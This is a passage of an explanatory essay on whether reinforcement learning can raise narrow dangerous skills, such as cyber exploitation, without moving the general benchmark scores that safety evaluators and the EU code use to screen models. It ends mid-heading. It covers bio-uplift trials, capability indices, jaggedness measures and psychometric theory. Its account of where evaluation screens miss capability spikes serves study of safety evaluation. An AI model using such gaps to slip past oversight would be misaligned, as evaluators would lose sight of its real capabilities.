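# Do capability gains from reinforcement learning break general-ability assumptions in safety evaluations?

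## What do safety evaluators infer from general benchmarks?

AI safety evaluations test whether a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. Developers run them before releasing a model, and governments and outside researchers run some of their own. The most informative tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators also rely on the model's scores on general benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, which are cheaper to run. A model that does badly on these benchmarks would probably not be much help to a weapons programme.

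This inference from general benchmarks assumes that a model's skills improve together. But much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, which developers aim at chosen kinds of task and which might improve some skills without the rest. This matters for company policies and some laws that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The funder Open Philanthropy pointed out in a call for research proposals that such rules need accurate evaluations.

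### Benchmarks and the two stages of training

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare different models on the same test. MMLU covers a broad range of academic and professional knowledge, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. A few benchmarks are more closely related to dangerous uses, such as WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers knowledge that could be useful to someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and researchers have to write a harder one.

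Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Researchers measure its prediction error as pretraining loss (lower is better) or as perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then turns the text predictor into something people can use. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the point at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on what models learn in post-training.

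Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the form of reinforcement learning that matters most for safety inferences. The model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. Developers choose the training tasks. The model may also get better at other kinds of task, which researchers call transfer, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

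### Direct tests of dangerous skills

A dangerous-capability evaluation directly tests a skill that could cause serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how AI companies run these evaluations. Some tests target a bottleneck, a single skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. Others simulate a large part of an attack. Testers might give biology novices a technical task related to engineering a pathogen, let some use the model while the others have only ordinary online resources, and compare how well the two groups do.

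Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, illustrate how much labour is involved even with small samples. The model's safety document, *System Card* (2026), describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists each had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve worked with Mythos Preview, ten with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and six with the internet alone. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. In a second trial, ten participants spent up to 16 hours each on plans for a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts graded the results. More than a dozen specialists also tested the model themselves.

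It also took so long that Anthropic ran the trials on an earlier snapshot of the model and relied partly on automated scores to judge that the finished model had comparable skills. Even slow evaluations can therefore depend partly on inference from quicker tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that companies can compare models on automated benchmarks within days, while bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It calls simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models.

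### The general-ability assumption

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that established general benchmarks were not designed to measure the large-scale risks that now worry European regulators, so evaluators rely on correlation to infer dangerous skills from the scores. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose tests of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and problem-solving because scores on these correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. Developers can then judge high-risk skills "without testing exhaustively in those areas".

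The premise behind this advice is the general-ability assumption: a model's scores on general benchmarks predict its level on skills that nobody tested, dangerous ones included. Evaluators seldom write the argument out, but in full it would go something like this:

1. Among models that evaluators have tested on both, a higher general score has gone with more of the dangerous skill.
2. The new model is enough like those models for the same relation to hold.
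3. The new model's general score is no higher than that of a model already known to be acceptable.
4. So the new model probably has no more of the dangerous skill than that model does.

Anyone with enough existing test results can check premise 1, and checking premise 3 takes a few days of automated testing. Premise 2 is harder to check because it concerns a model whose dangerous skills nobody has yet measured, and a change in how developers train models could make it false.

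Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion is only probable. If the correlation between the general score and the dangerous skill were 0.9, which is very high, the errors in predicting models' skill from their general scores would still have a standard deviation about 44% as large as that of the skill itself (the square root of 1 − 0.9²). An evaluator therefore needs a margin for error, and a larger one as a model nears the level that would cause alarm. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that, close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards a dangerous capability.

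### When a low score ends the inquiry

The consequences of a wrong assumption depend largely on how the evaluator uses the general score. An evaluator who runs direct tests because a model scored high wastes some testing if the assumption is wrong, but one who skips direct tests because a model scored low misses a dangerous skill.

Some companies exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation from dangerous-capability evaluations, unless the model is specialised in a worrying way, for example through training mainly on biological sequences. Models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures such as GPQA are typically exempt too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this early screening "itself serves as sufficient evidence of lower risk". That conclusion rests almost entirely on the general-ability assumption, because developers don't test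 these models directly for dangerous capabilities. The Forum also warns that two models can perform alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow field that matters for risk, and it leaves domain experts to spot such cases.

European rules contain a more careful version. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to meet them. The code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant text, gives the conditions. The reference model must normally have come through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the company must know it well. The company must also foresee no materially different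 way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk.

The remaining condition is that the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on "light-weight" benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk in question. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk, but it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it does not know about the reference model.

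The second sort of benchmark makes a big difference because a company that wants to call its model similarly safe with respect to cyber attacks must test cyber skill as well as general knowledge and mathematics. The assumption remains in a narrower form, since a quick benchmark still substitutes for a full evaluation. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim exemption from independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies do not need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for such models.

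The same kind of quick test matters much less elsewhere in the code. Companies commit to running "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points during a model's life, such as when training computation passes a threshold, and to investigating further if the results warrant it. Whatever the results, they carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market, unless they can rely on earlier work that still applies. A misleading score at one of these checkpoints may delay a discovery, but it does not end the evaluation process.

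### Computation as a stand-in for ability

The AI Act itself classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, with two thresholds described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Above 10²³ arithmetic operations, a model counts as general-purpose, and its provider must meet transparency duties and comply with copyright law. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes a systemic risk, and the provider must also keep the model safe and secure.

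The inference runs from computation to general ability, and then from general ability to danger. Crossing the higher compute threshold only triggers scrutiny. The provider of a model below it is exempt from the safety duties unless regulators have another reason to step in, so the threshold doesn't distinguish a weak model from a dangerous specialized one.

The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter doubt the threshold for a different reason. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they explain that they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies, but hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Among other remedies, they want the European Commission to explore thresholds based on capability. Raising the compute threshold would also cause problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports,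 citing Kaplan, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold ten times higher than Europe's would have missed most of them. Wherever the threshold is set, the amount of computation doesn't show which skills it was used to train.

### Trend lines and Anthropic's capability index

Evaluators also draw conclusions from trends in general scores. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) is an explicit example. It uses a model's release date to predict the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. It then uses that rating to predict scores on SWE-Bench, the cybersecurity challenges in Cybench and the AI research tasks in RE-Bench. Such forecasts help people plan which tests to build, and a wrong forecast does little harm as long as somebody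 runs the tests.

Anthropic uses a trend line to help answer a safety question. The line builds on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single public scale. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and places both on that scale. A model that does well on hard benchmarks scores high, and a model tested on only some of the benchmarks still gets a score, with wider error bars. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, adds the company's internal benchmarks. Anthropic says it calibrated the AECI for Mythos Preview using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so AECI scores do not match those on the public index.

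The AECI helps Anthropic judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Under the company's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses a critical threshold if it can replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress by automating research, so that roughly two years of progress happen in one. Anthropic plots its best models' AECI scores against time, fits separate straight lines to the earlier and later models, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The company reasons that if general ability is not accelerating, AI cannot be causing an acceleration, but if it is accelerating, someone has to investigate the cause.

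The index did rise faster with Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the break. To find the cause, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that human researchers were responsible for them. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Because research also needs computing power, the company estimated that this gain would less than double overall progress. It decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, particularly the senior ones, which it judged from daily use rather than from the index.

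So the AECI is one input to one decision. Anthropic tested biological and cyber skills directly, and it limited access to the model because of a leap in cyber skill, not because of a value on the index. But its reasoning about AI research uses something like the general-ability assumption. Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview might greatly speed up the company's work through a few narrow skills. It thought this unlikely by default, partly because an extreme specialised skill in a core area would be obvious to the staff. That seems fair for AI research, which the staff do with the model every day, but it would be less reassuring about weapons, where hardly anyone at the company would have a chance to notice such a skill.

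Anthropic acknowledges that the index's trend is based on few models, that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely, and that choosing other equally reasonable benchmarks could change it. More direct evidence has since appeared. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside evaluator's view of the same question, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

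### Which general number?

A dispute from late 2026 shows that the choice of measure can matter a great deal. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most techniques for building AI simply harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. On that view, pretraining loss is the measure to track, and Pachocki proposed that developers use it to inform shared safety standards, including limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

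Loss, however, is a measurement of the first stage of training only. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures that Kaplan put forward in reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists advances outside pretraining among the problems that Pachocki's original post acknowledges.

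An index built from benchmarks picks up gains from post-training, at least on the subjects its benchmarks cover. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best public index score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. But because the index is a kind of average, two models with different strengths can get the same score. A large gain on a skill that none of the benchmarks test also doesn't change the score.

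Direct tests would normally make up for this, and companies do run them on the leading models, but some of those tests are now too easy to help. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the suite could no longer help rule out a dangerous level of skill. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same problem affects the whole field, where companies justify releases partly by citing upper limits on what a model can do. As such tests run out, more of the argument rests on trends and personal judgement.

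### Training on chosen tasks

A model's abilities can be uneven without undermining the inference from general scores to dangerous skills. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview managed vague, week-long tasks poorly but outdid strong human experts on well-defined research problems. That profile would be strange in a person, but if every model shared it, a general score would still predict dangerous skills well. The inference becomes unreliable when models differ in potentially harmful skills in ways that their general scores do not reveal.

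A developer might take a model that passed all its safety checks last year and train it at length with RLVR to find and exploit software flaws, perhaps only to make it a better tool for security engineers. RLVR suits this task because a computer can check whether an exploit works. If the model's scores in science, mathematics and general knowledge barely move, its general score stays level with last year's. Evaluators following the four-step argument would still conclude that the model is probably no more dangerous, although it has become much better at breaking into computers. Premise 2 fails here because none of the models behind the old correlation had this kind of training. A cyber benchmark would detect the change if one existed that covered the right skill and was still hard enough to measure the improvement, but a company that screened only on general benchmarks would have no reason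 to run it.

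## How is general ability measured, and what would it mean for it to weaken?

How badly a general score can mislead evaluators about a dangerous skill depends on how closely that skill normally follows general ability and how far individual models deviate from the usual relation. Psychologists have studied both quantities in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now apply versions of their methods to language models.

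### The one-factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects were all positively correlated. A child who did well in English tended to do well in mathematics too. This pattern, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively across a population, is now called the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single general factor that affects every grade, plus something particular to each subject.

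To write this as an equation, we first put all the tests on one scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation (SD) above average on any test. The model for each test is:

x = w × G + s + e

Here x is the test-taker's standardised score on one test, and G is their general ability, which is also standardised and is the same for every test. The loading, w, is how strongly scores on this test depend on G. The specific part, s, is skill that matters for this test but not for the others, and e is measurement error from things like lucky guesses or badly worded questions. The model assumes that G, s and e are uncorrelated, and that one test's specific part and error are uncorrelated with another's.

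Because the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the score, which is 1. General ability contributes w², so with a loading of 0.9 it accounts for 81% of the variation in scores. Specific variance and error make up the other 19%. The residual, the gap between the actual score and the score predicted from general ability, has a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44.

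The model also predicts how strongly any two tests correlate. For standardised scores, the correlation is the average of x₁ × x₂ across all test-takers. Multiplying out the two equations gives one term, w₁w₂G², and several others that each contain a specific part or an error. Those others average to zero, since nothing in them is correlated. G² averages 1, because G has a variance of 1. This leaves:

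correlation between test 1 and test 2 = w₁ × w₂

So tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between AI benchmarks from different categories, which is what two tests with loadings of about 0.82 each would produce.

This rule makes the model testable. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 4 times the correlation between tests 2 and 3. Both products contain the same four loadings, and here both come to about 0.30. According to the lecture notes *Factor Analysis* (2010), Spearman's school grades approximately satisfied this equality, but larger and more varied sets of intelligence tests did not. Psychologists then added factors for groups of related tests. Most kept a general factor as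 the largest, so the one-factor model remains an approximation.

### Estimating an ability that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot observe the general factor, G, directly, so they estimate it from test scores. The three main methods differ in how they treat the variation in scores that G does not explain.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest method. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In an example from the essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), two components describe 83% of the variance in ten attributes of car models. The first is roughly the car's size, and the second separates sports cars from minivans. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*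 applies PCA to language models' benchmark scores. The first component has positive weights on all the benchmarks.

PCA has no separate term for error. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that using PCA to measure abilities means assuming that all the variance is shared between tests. If an odd answer format on one benchmark lowers some models' scores, that effect ends up in the estimates of their ability.

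Factor analysis fits the one-factor model's equation, or a version with several factors, and gives each test its own leftover term. In an exploratory analysis, researchers estimate all the loadings from the data. For a confirmatory analysis, they decide beforehand which tests depend on which factors, then check whether the observed correlations fit that structure.

A general factor can appear in test results even when they have no common cause. *g, a Statistical Myth* explains that if all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, a general factor will always appear, as a matter of algebra. That factor will often describe much of the variance. In the essay's simulation, which drew positive correlations between five imaginary tests at random a thousand times, one factor described 47% of the variance on average, although the correlations had no common cause.

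The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had made a similar point in the 1910s. Suppose the mind has many independent abilities and each test draws on a large number of them. Any two tests will then draw on some of the same abilities, so their scores will correlate, and factor analysis will find a general factor that corresponds to no single thing in the mind.

Why scores rise together matters when training changes, though it doesn't seem to matter for models like those already tested, as long as the predictions work. In its analysis of benchmark scores, Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer can only raise everything together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but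 only in the contingent one could a developer improve a single dangerous skill without improving the rest.

Another reason for caution is that AI models are an unusual population for statistical analysis. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and that the population changes quickly. Models also differ enormously in size, which affects performance on most tasks, so a general factor may partly reflect size. If the correlations in past data came largely from comparing small models with big ones, they may not hold across models of the same size that had different reinforcement learning.

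### The formula behind the capability index

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version used for its capability index:

performance = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's general capability (the index value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

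Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and a model's expected score rises from 39% at an index value of 140 to 59% at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the expected score rises from 25% to 72% over the same range. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level better, but it is less useful for models far above or below that level, which nearly all score close to 100% or 0%.

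A slope is similar to a loading, but it gives only the rise in score for each extra point of ability. A loading also reflects how widely scores scatter around the prediction. Epoch AI estimates that scatter separately for each benchmark.

The fitting procedure estimates every C, D and α at once, using only benchmark scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

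Each model gets only one value of C, so the formula can only treat unusual skill at one kind of task as scatter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities. The paper uses one because it was the simplest thing to try.

### Jagged compared with what?

People often describe AI models as "jagged", meaning that their skills are uneven. The word has at least three meanings in this debate, depending on what those skills are compared with, and these meanings have different consequences for safety.

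The most common comparison is with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, measures AI systems against human cognitive abilities. It finds them strong in general knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but very weak at continuing to learn from experience, a combination few people have.

A model can also be jagged compared with other models, meaning that some of its scores differ from what its general ability predicts, given how other models perform. Ho and colleagues looked for these differences, or residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have different priorities.

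Finally, people sometimes mean that newer models are more or less jagged than older ones. Jaggedness could change when models are compared with people, when they are compared with each other, or both. For example, if every developer fixed the same weakness in visual reasoning, models would become more like people, but the differences between models might not change.

The general-ability assumption depends on the comparison with other models. But an evaluator who knew that one company's models always did better at programming than their general scores suggested could still adjust the prediction. A residual, the gap between actual and predicted performance, is more dangerous when nobody has a reason to expect it.

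### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

The most explicit attempt to put a number on jaggedness uses people as the baseline. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, start by converting a model's result on each task into a z-score. This is the number of human standard deviations by which the model beats, or falls short of, the human average. They cap z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores:

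J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

where z̄ is the model's mean z-score. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0, which the paper calls perfectly smooth.

Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI:

| Model | z in mathematics | z in visual reasoning | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
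| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 3.01, so J is about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap is 1.82, so J is 0.91. On these figures, the newer model is better overall. Its scores are also more even across the two tasks, because it improved more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method, and they would be very weak evidence of a trend. Another pair of tasks could easily have given a rise, such as one skill the developer had trained hard and one it had ignored. The human baselines also differ, with experts for the mathematics task and a more general group for the puzzles.

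The scoring also makes a fall more likely. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15 on the mathematics test, so its z-score there could hardly rise, but it could still improve a lot on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of about 0.47, regardless of its other skills.

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) might make models more jagged, because it pushes them towards specific goals, and that more or different pretraining data might have the opposite effect. They don't test this, but suggest that developers measure it. They also expect a rise in a model's "floor", its general level across skills, to make dangerous spikes more likely, but warn that anyone who tracked only the floor could miss a spike.

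Because the index caps z-scores, a model that went from 3 to 6 standard deviations above human experts at exploiting software would have the same J as before. The full profile of uncapped scores would show the increase.

### When all models share one odd profile

A high J is compatible with a general-ability assumption that works perfectly. Suppose that every model's z-score on a skill is the model's general level plus a fixed amount for that skill: +1.5 for biology knowledge, +0.5 for programming and −2 for visual reasoning. Three such models might look like this, with people again as the baseline:

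| Model | General level | Biology knowledge | Programming | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

All three models are very jagged compared with people. Each has a J of 1.47, nearly the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the worked example. But they are not jagged at all compared with one another. C beats B and B beats A on every skill, as their general levels would suggest, and anyone who knew a model's general level could work out its biology score exactly.

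A fourth model, D, scores 0 on all three skills. Its J is 0, so it is perfectly smooth compared with people and the smoothest model in the group. But its general level is the same as B's, and an evaluator who had learned from the other three models would expect it to score −2 on visual reasoning, which is two standard deviations too low.

Real models seem to share much of their capability profile. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated eight broad capabilities for six models from Google and OpenAI. They used benchmark questions that an AI judge had rated for how much of each capability they required. The six profiles had "remarkably similar" shapes. Stored knowledge was the strongest capability for five of the models, and all six were weak at reasoning about physical objects. The estimates varied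 much more across capabilities than across models.

Still, the match was not perfect. In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and the next-best model scored 2.37, while scores for knowledge and language differed relatively little between models. The strongest models led because of particular skills, as one would expect if developers were choosing what to improve. Six models from two companies are too few to establish how common this is, and none of the eight capabilities was itself a dangerous skill.

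### What a weaker relation does to a safety margin

What matters to an evaluator, then, is the size of the residuals on dangerous skills. A made-up example shows how much depends on it. Take a group of existing models and measure both general ability and skill at exploiting software flaws in standard deviations across that group. Suppose that:

- a new model is 1 SD above average in general ability;
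- the evaluators consider a model dangerous if its exploit skill is 2 SD above average;
- each extra SD of general ability goes with 0.9 SD of exploit skill.

The predicted skill is 0.9, which is 1.1 below the threshold. With a loading of 0.9, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the model would have to exceed the predicted skill by about 2.5 residual standard deviations to be dangerous. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 0.6%.

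Next, suppose developers start training their models on different sets of tasks, and the residual SD doubles to 0.87. The model's general score and predicted skill stay the same, but the threshold is now about 1.3 residual SDs away, so the chance of crossing it is about 10%. Among 50 models with this general score, evaluators should expect about five dangerous ones, where before they would most likely have found none.

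The correlation between general ability and exploit skill would be a weak warning sign. If the new models vary as much in general ability as the old ones did, the correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.72, which most researchers would still call strong. It can also fall without any change in the residuals if the models being compared are closer together in general ability (restriction of range). Evaluators would do better to track the residual SD, in units that stay fixed from year to year.

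This example keeps the slope at 0.9 and adds new variation, so exploit skill becomes more variable overall. The general factor could also weaken in the sense psychologists usually have in mind, where specific skill accounts for more of the variation and general ability for less, while the total stays the same. A residual SD of 0.87 then implies a loading of 0.5, so the predicted skill drops to 0.5. The chance of crossing the threshold is about 4%, which is lower than 10% but still about seven times the original figure.

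The inference can also fail even if the slope and the residuals stay the same. If every developer began training on exploits, all the new models might gain, say, half a standard deviation of exploit skill at each level of general ability. The correlation among them could still be 0.9, but the chance that our model is dangerous would rise to between 8% and 9% because the evaluators would be using an outdated line. They could correct the line by testing some of the new models directly.

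These percentages are based on observed residuals, which include measurement error, so the true spread of skill is somewhat narrower than test scores suggest. The normal distribution also treats residuals as random, but a developer who spends months training a model on exploits is deliberately trying to raise that skill. An evaluator who knows about such training should expect a large positive residual and test the skill directly, even if the average model with that general score is safe.

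## Does general ability matter less among the most able people?

The one-factor model gives each test a single loading, so it assumes that general ability matters equally at every level. Spearman came to doubt this, and in 1927 he suggested that general ability accounts for less of the variation in test scores among more able people, a hypothesis now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If something similar held for AI models, general scores would become a worse guide to particular skills just as models became capable enough to cause serious harm.

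Most studies of people have found at least a small effect in the direction Spearman expected. Psychologists still disagree about its size and how much of it comes from the tests themselves. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), a study of the Wechsler intelligence tests, described the evidence as inconclusive.

### Spearman's two groups of children

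Spearman compared two groups of children on 12 tests. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.466 among 78 normal children and 0.782 among 22 whom Spearman labelled "defective".

If all 12 tests had the same loading on general ability, their average correlation would equal the share of variation that general ability accounts for. Under that simplifying assumption, the share was about 78% among the less able children and 47% among the others.

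The law of diminishing returns takes its name from economics, where a farmer who keeps adding workers to one field gets a smaller extra harvest from each new worker. Spearman thought of general ability as a kind of mental energy, or as fuel for engines that each do a specific job. More fuel helps an engine that is short of it much more than one that has plenty. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote his conclusion that the more of this energy a person has, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments in it".

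### The effect in larger samples

Psychologists largely forgot the idea until Detterman and Daniel revived it in 1989. They took the samples that had supplied the norms for two standard IQ tests, one for children and one for adults, and sorted each sample into five ability groups. Tucker-Drob reports that the average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest groups, with IQs below 78, to about 0.4 in the highest, with IQs above 122. Fogarty and Stankov give the figures without correction for attenuation (the weakening of correlations by imperfect measurement):

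| Ability group | Children's test | Adults' test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Middle | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Highest | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The correlations roughly halve from the least able group to the most able, but almost two-thirds of the fall comes between the lowest group and the next one up. The two most able groups hardly differ. These data show that people with very low scores differ from everyone else, but they give weaker support to a claim about the most able.

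Later researchers split their samples more carefully, so that scores in the low and high groups had similar distributions. In the studies Tucker-Drob reviews, the gap between the groups varies widely. Among 10,500 schoolchildren aged 14 to 17, the first principal component accounted for only about 2 percentage points more of the variance in the low-ability group than in the high-ability group. Among 6,359 people aged 2 to 95, a single factor accounted for 52% of the variance in the low-ability group and 29% in the high-ability group. One careful study of older twins found no difference.

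Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, pooled 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. They found that both the correlations between tests and the tests' loadings on the general factor fall as ability rises, and that this effect stayed nearly constant throughout the period. Such a regular pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. However, critics of the law think most of the studies share a fault, which pooling would not remove.

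### Fitting one curve to everybody

Any split into low and high groups puts the dividing line somewhere arbitrary. Tucker-Drob avoided the split by fitting a single curve to people of all levels. The data came from 6,273 people aged 4 to 101, chosen to represent the US population, who took tests of seven broad abilities such as reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed. Leaving out the adjustments for age, the equation for each ability was:

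ability = a + w × G + c × G² + u

Here a is the average level, G is general ability in standard deviations and u is the part of the ability that general ability doesn't explain. The new term is c × G². If c is zero, the relation is a straight line and an extra unit of G always adds w. If c is negative, the line bends downwards and an extra unit of G adds w + 2cG, which shrinks as G rises. Spearman's law predicts a negative c.

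Tucker-Drob fitted the equation separately to schoolchildren, college students and other adults, which gave 21 estimates of c. All 21 were negative, and 11 were significant at the 1% level. For reasoning in the adult group, w was about 17.8 and c about −3.2. An adult 1.5 SD below average in general ability, near the 7th percentile, would therefore gain about 27 points of reasoning per extra SD of general ability, while one at the 93rd percentile would gain about 8. On this scale, a 10-point advantage over a question's difficulty means a 75% chance of answering it correctly. Across all seven abilities together, the general factor's share of the variance was about 20 to 45 percentage points lower at the 93rd percentile than at the 7th.

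A preprint, *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, applied the same kind of model to 42,207 German children and adolescents from 29 samples. The average c was −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028). Even a c this small changes the slope noticeably over the range of ability. If scores are standardised, a test with a slope of 0.70 for an average child would have a slope of 0.84 near the 7th percentile and 0.56 near the 93rd. If the unexplained variance is also constant, general ability would account for about 58% of the variance at the lower level and 38% at the higher. This gap of 20 percentage points is at the bottom of Tucker-Drob's range.

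### Why skills might come apart

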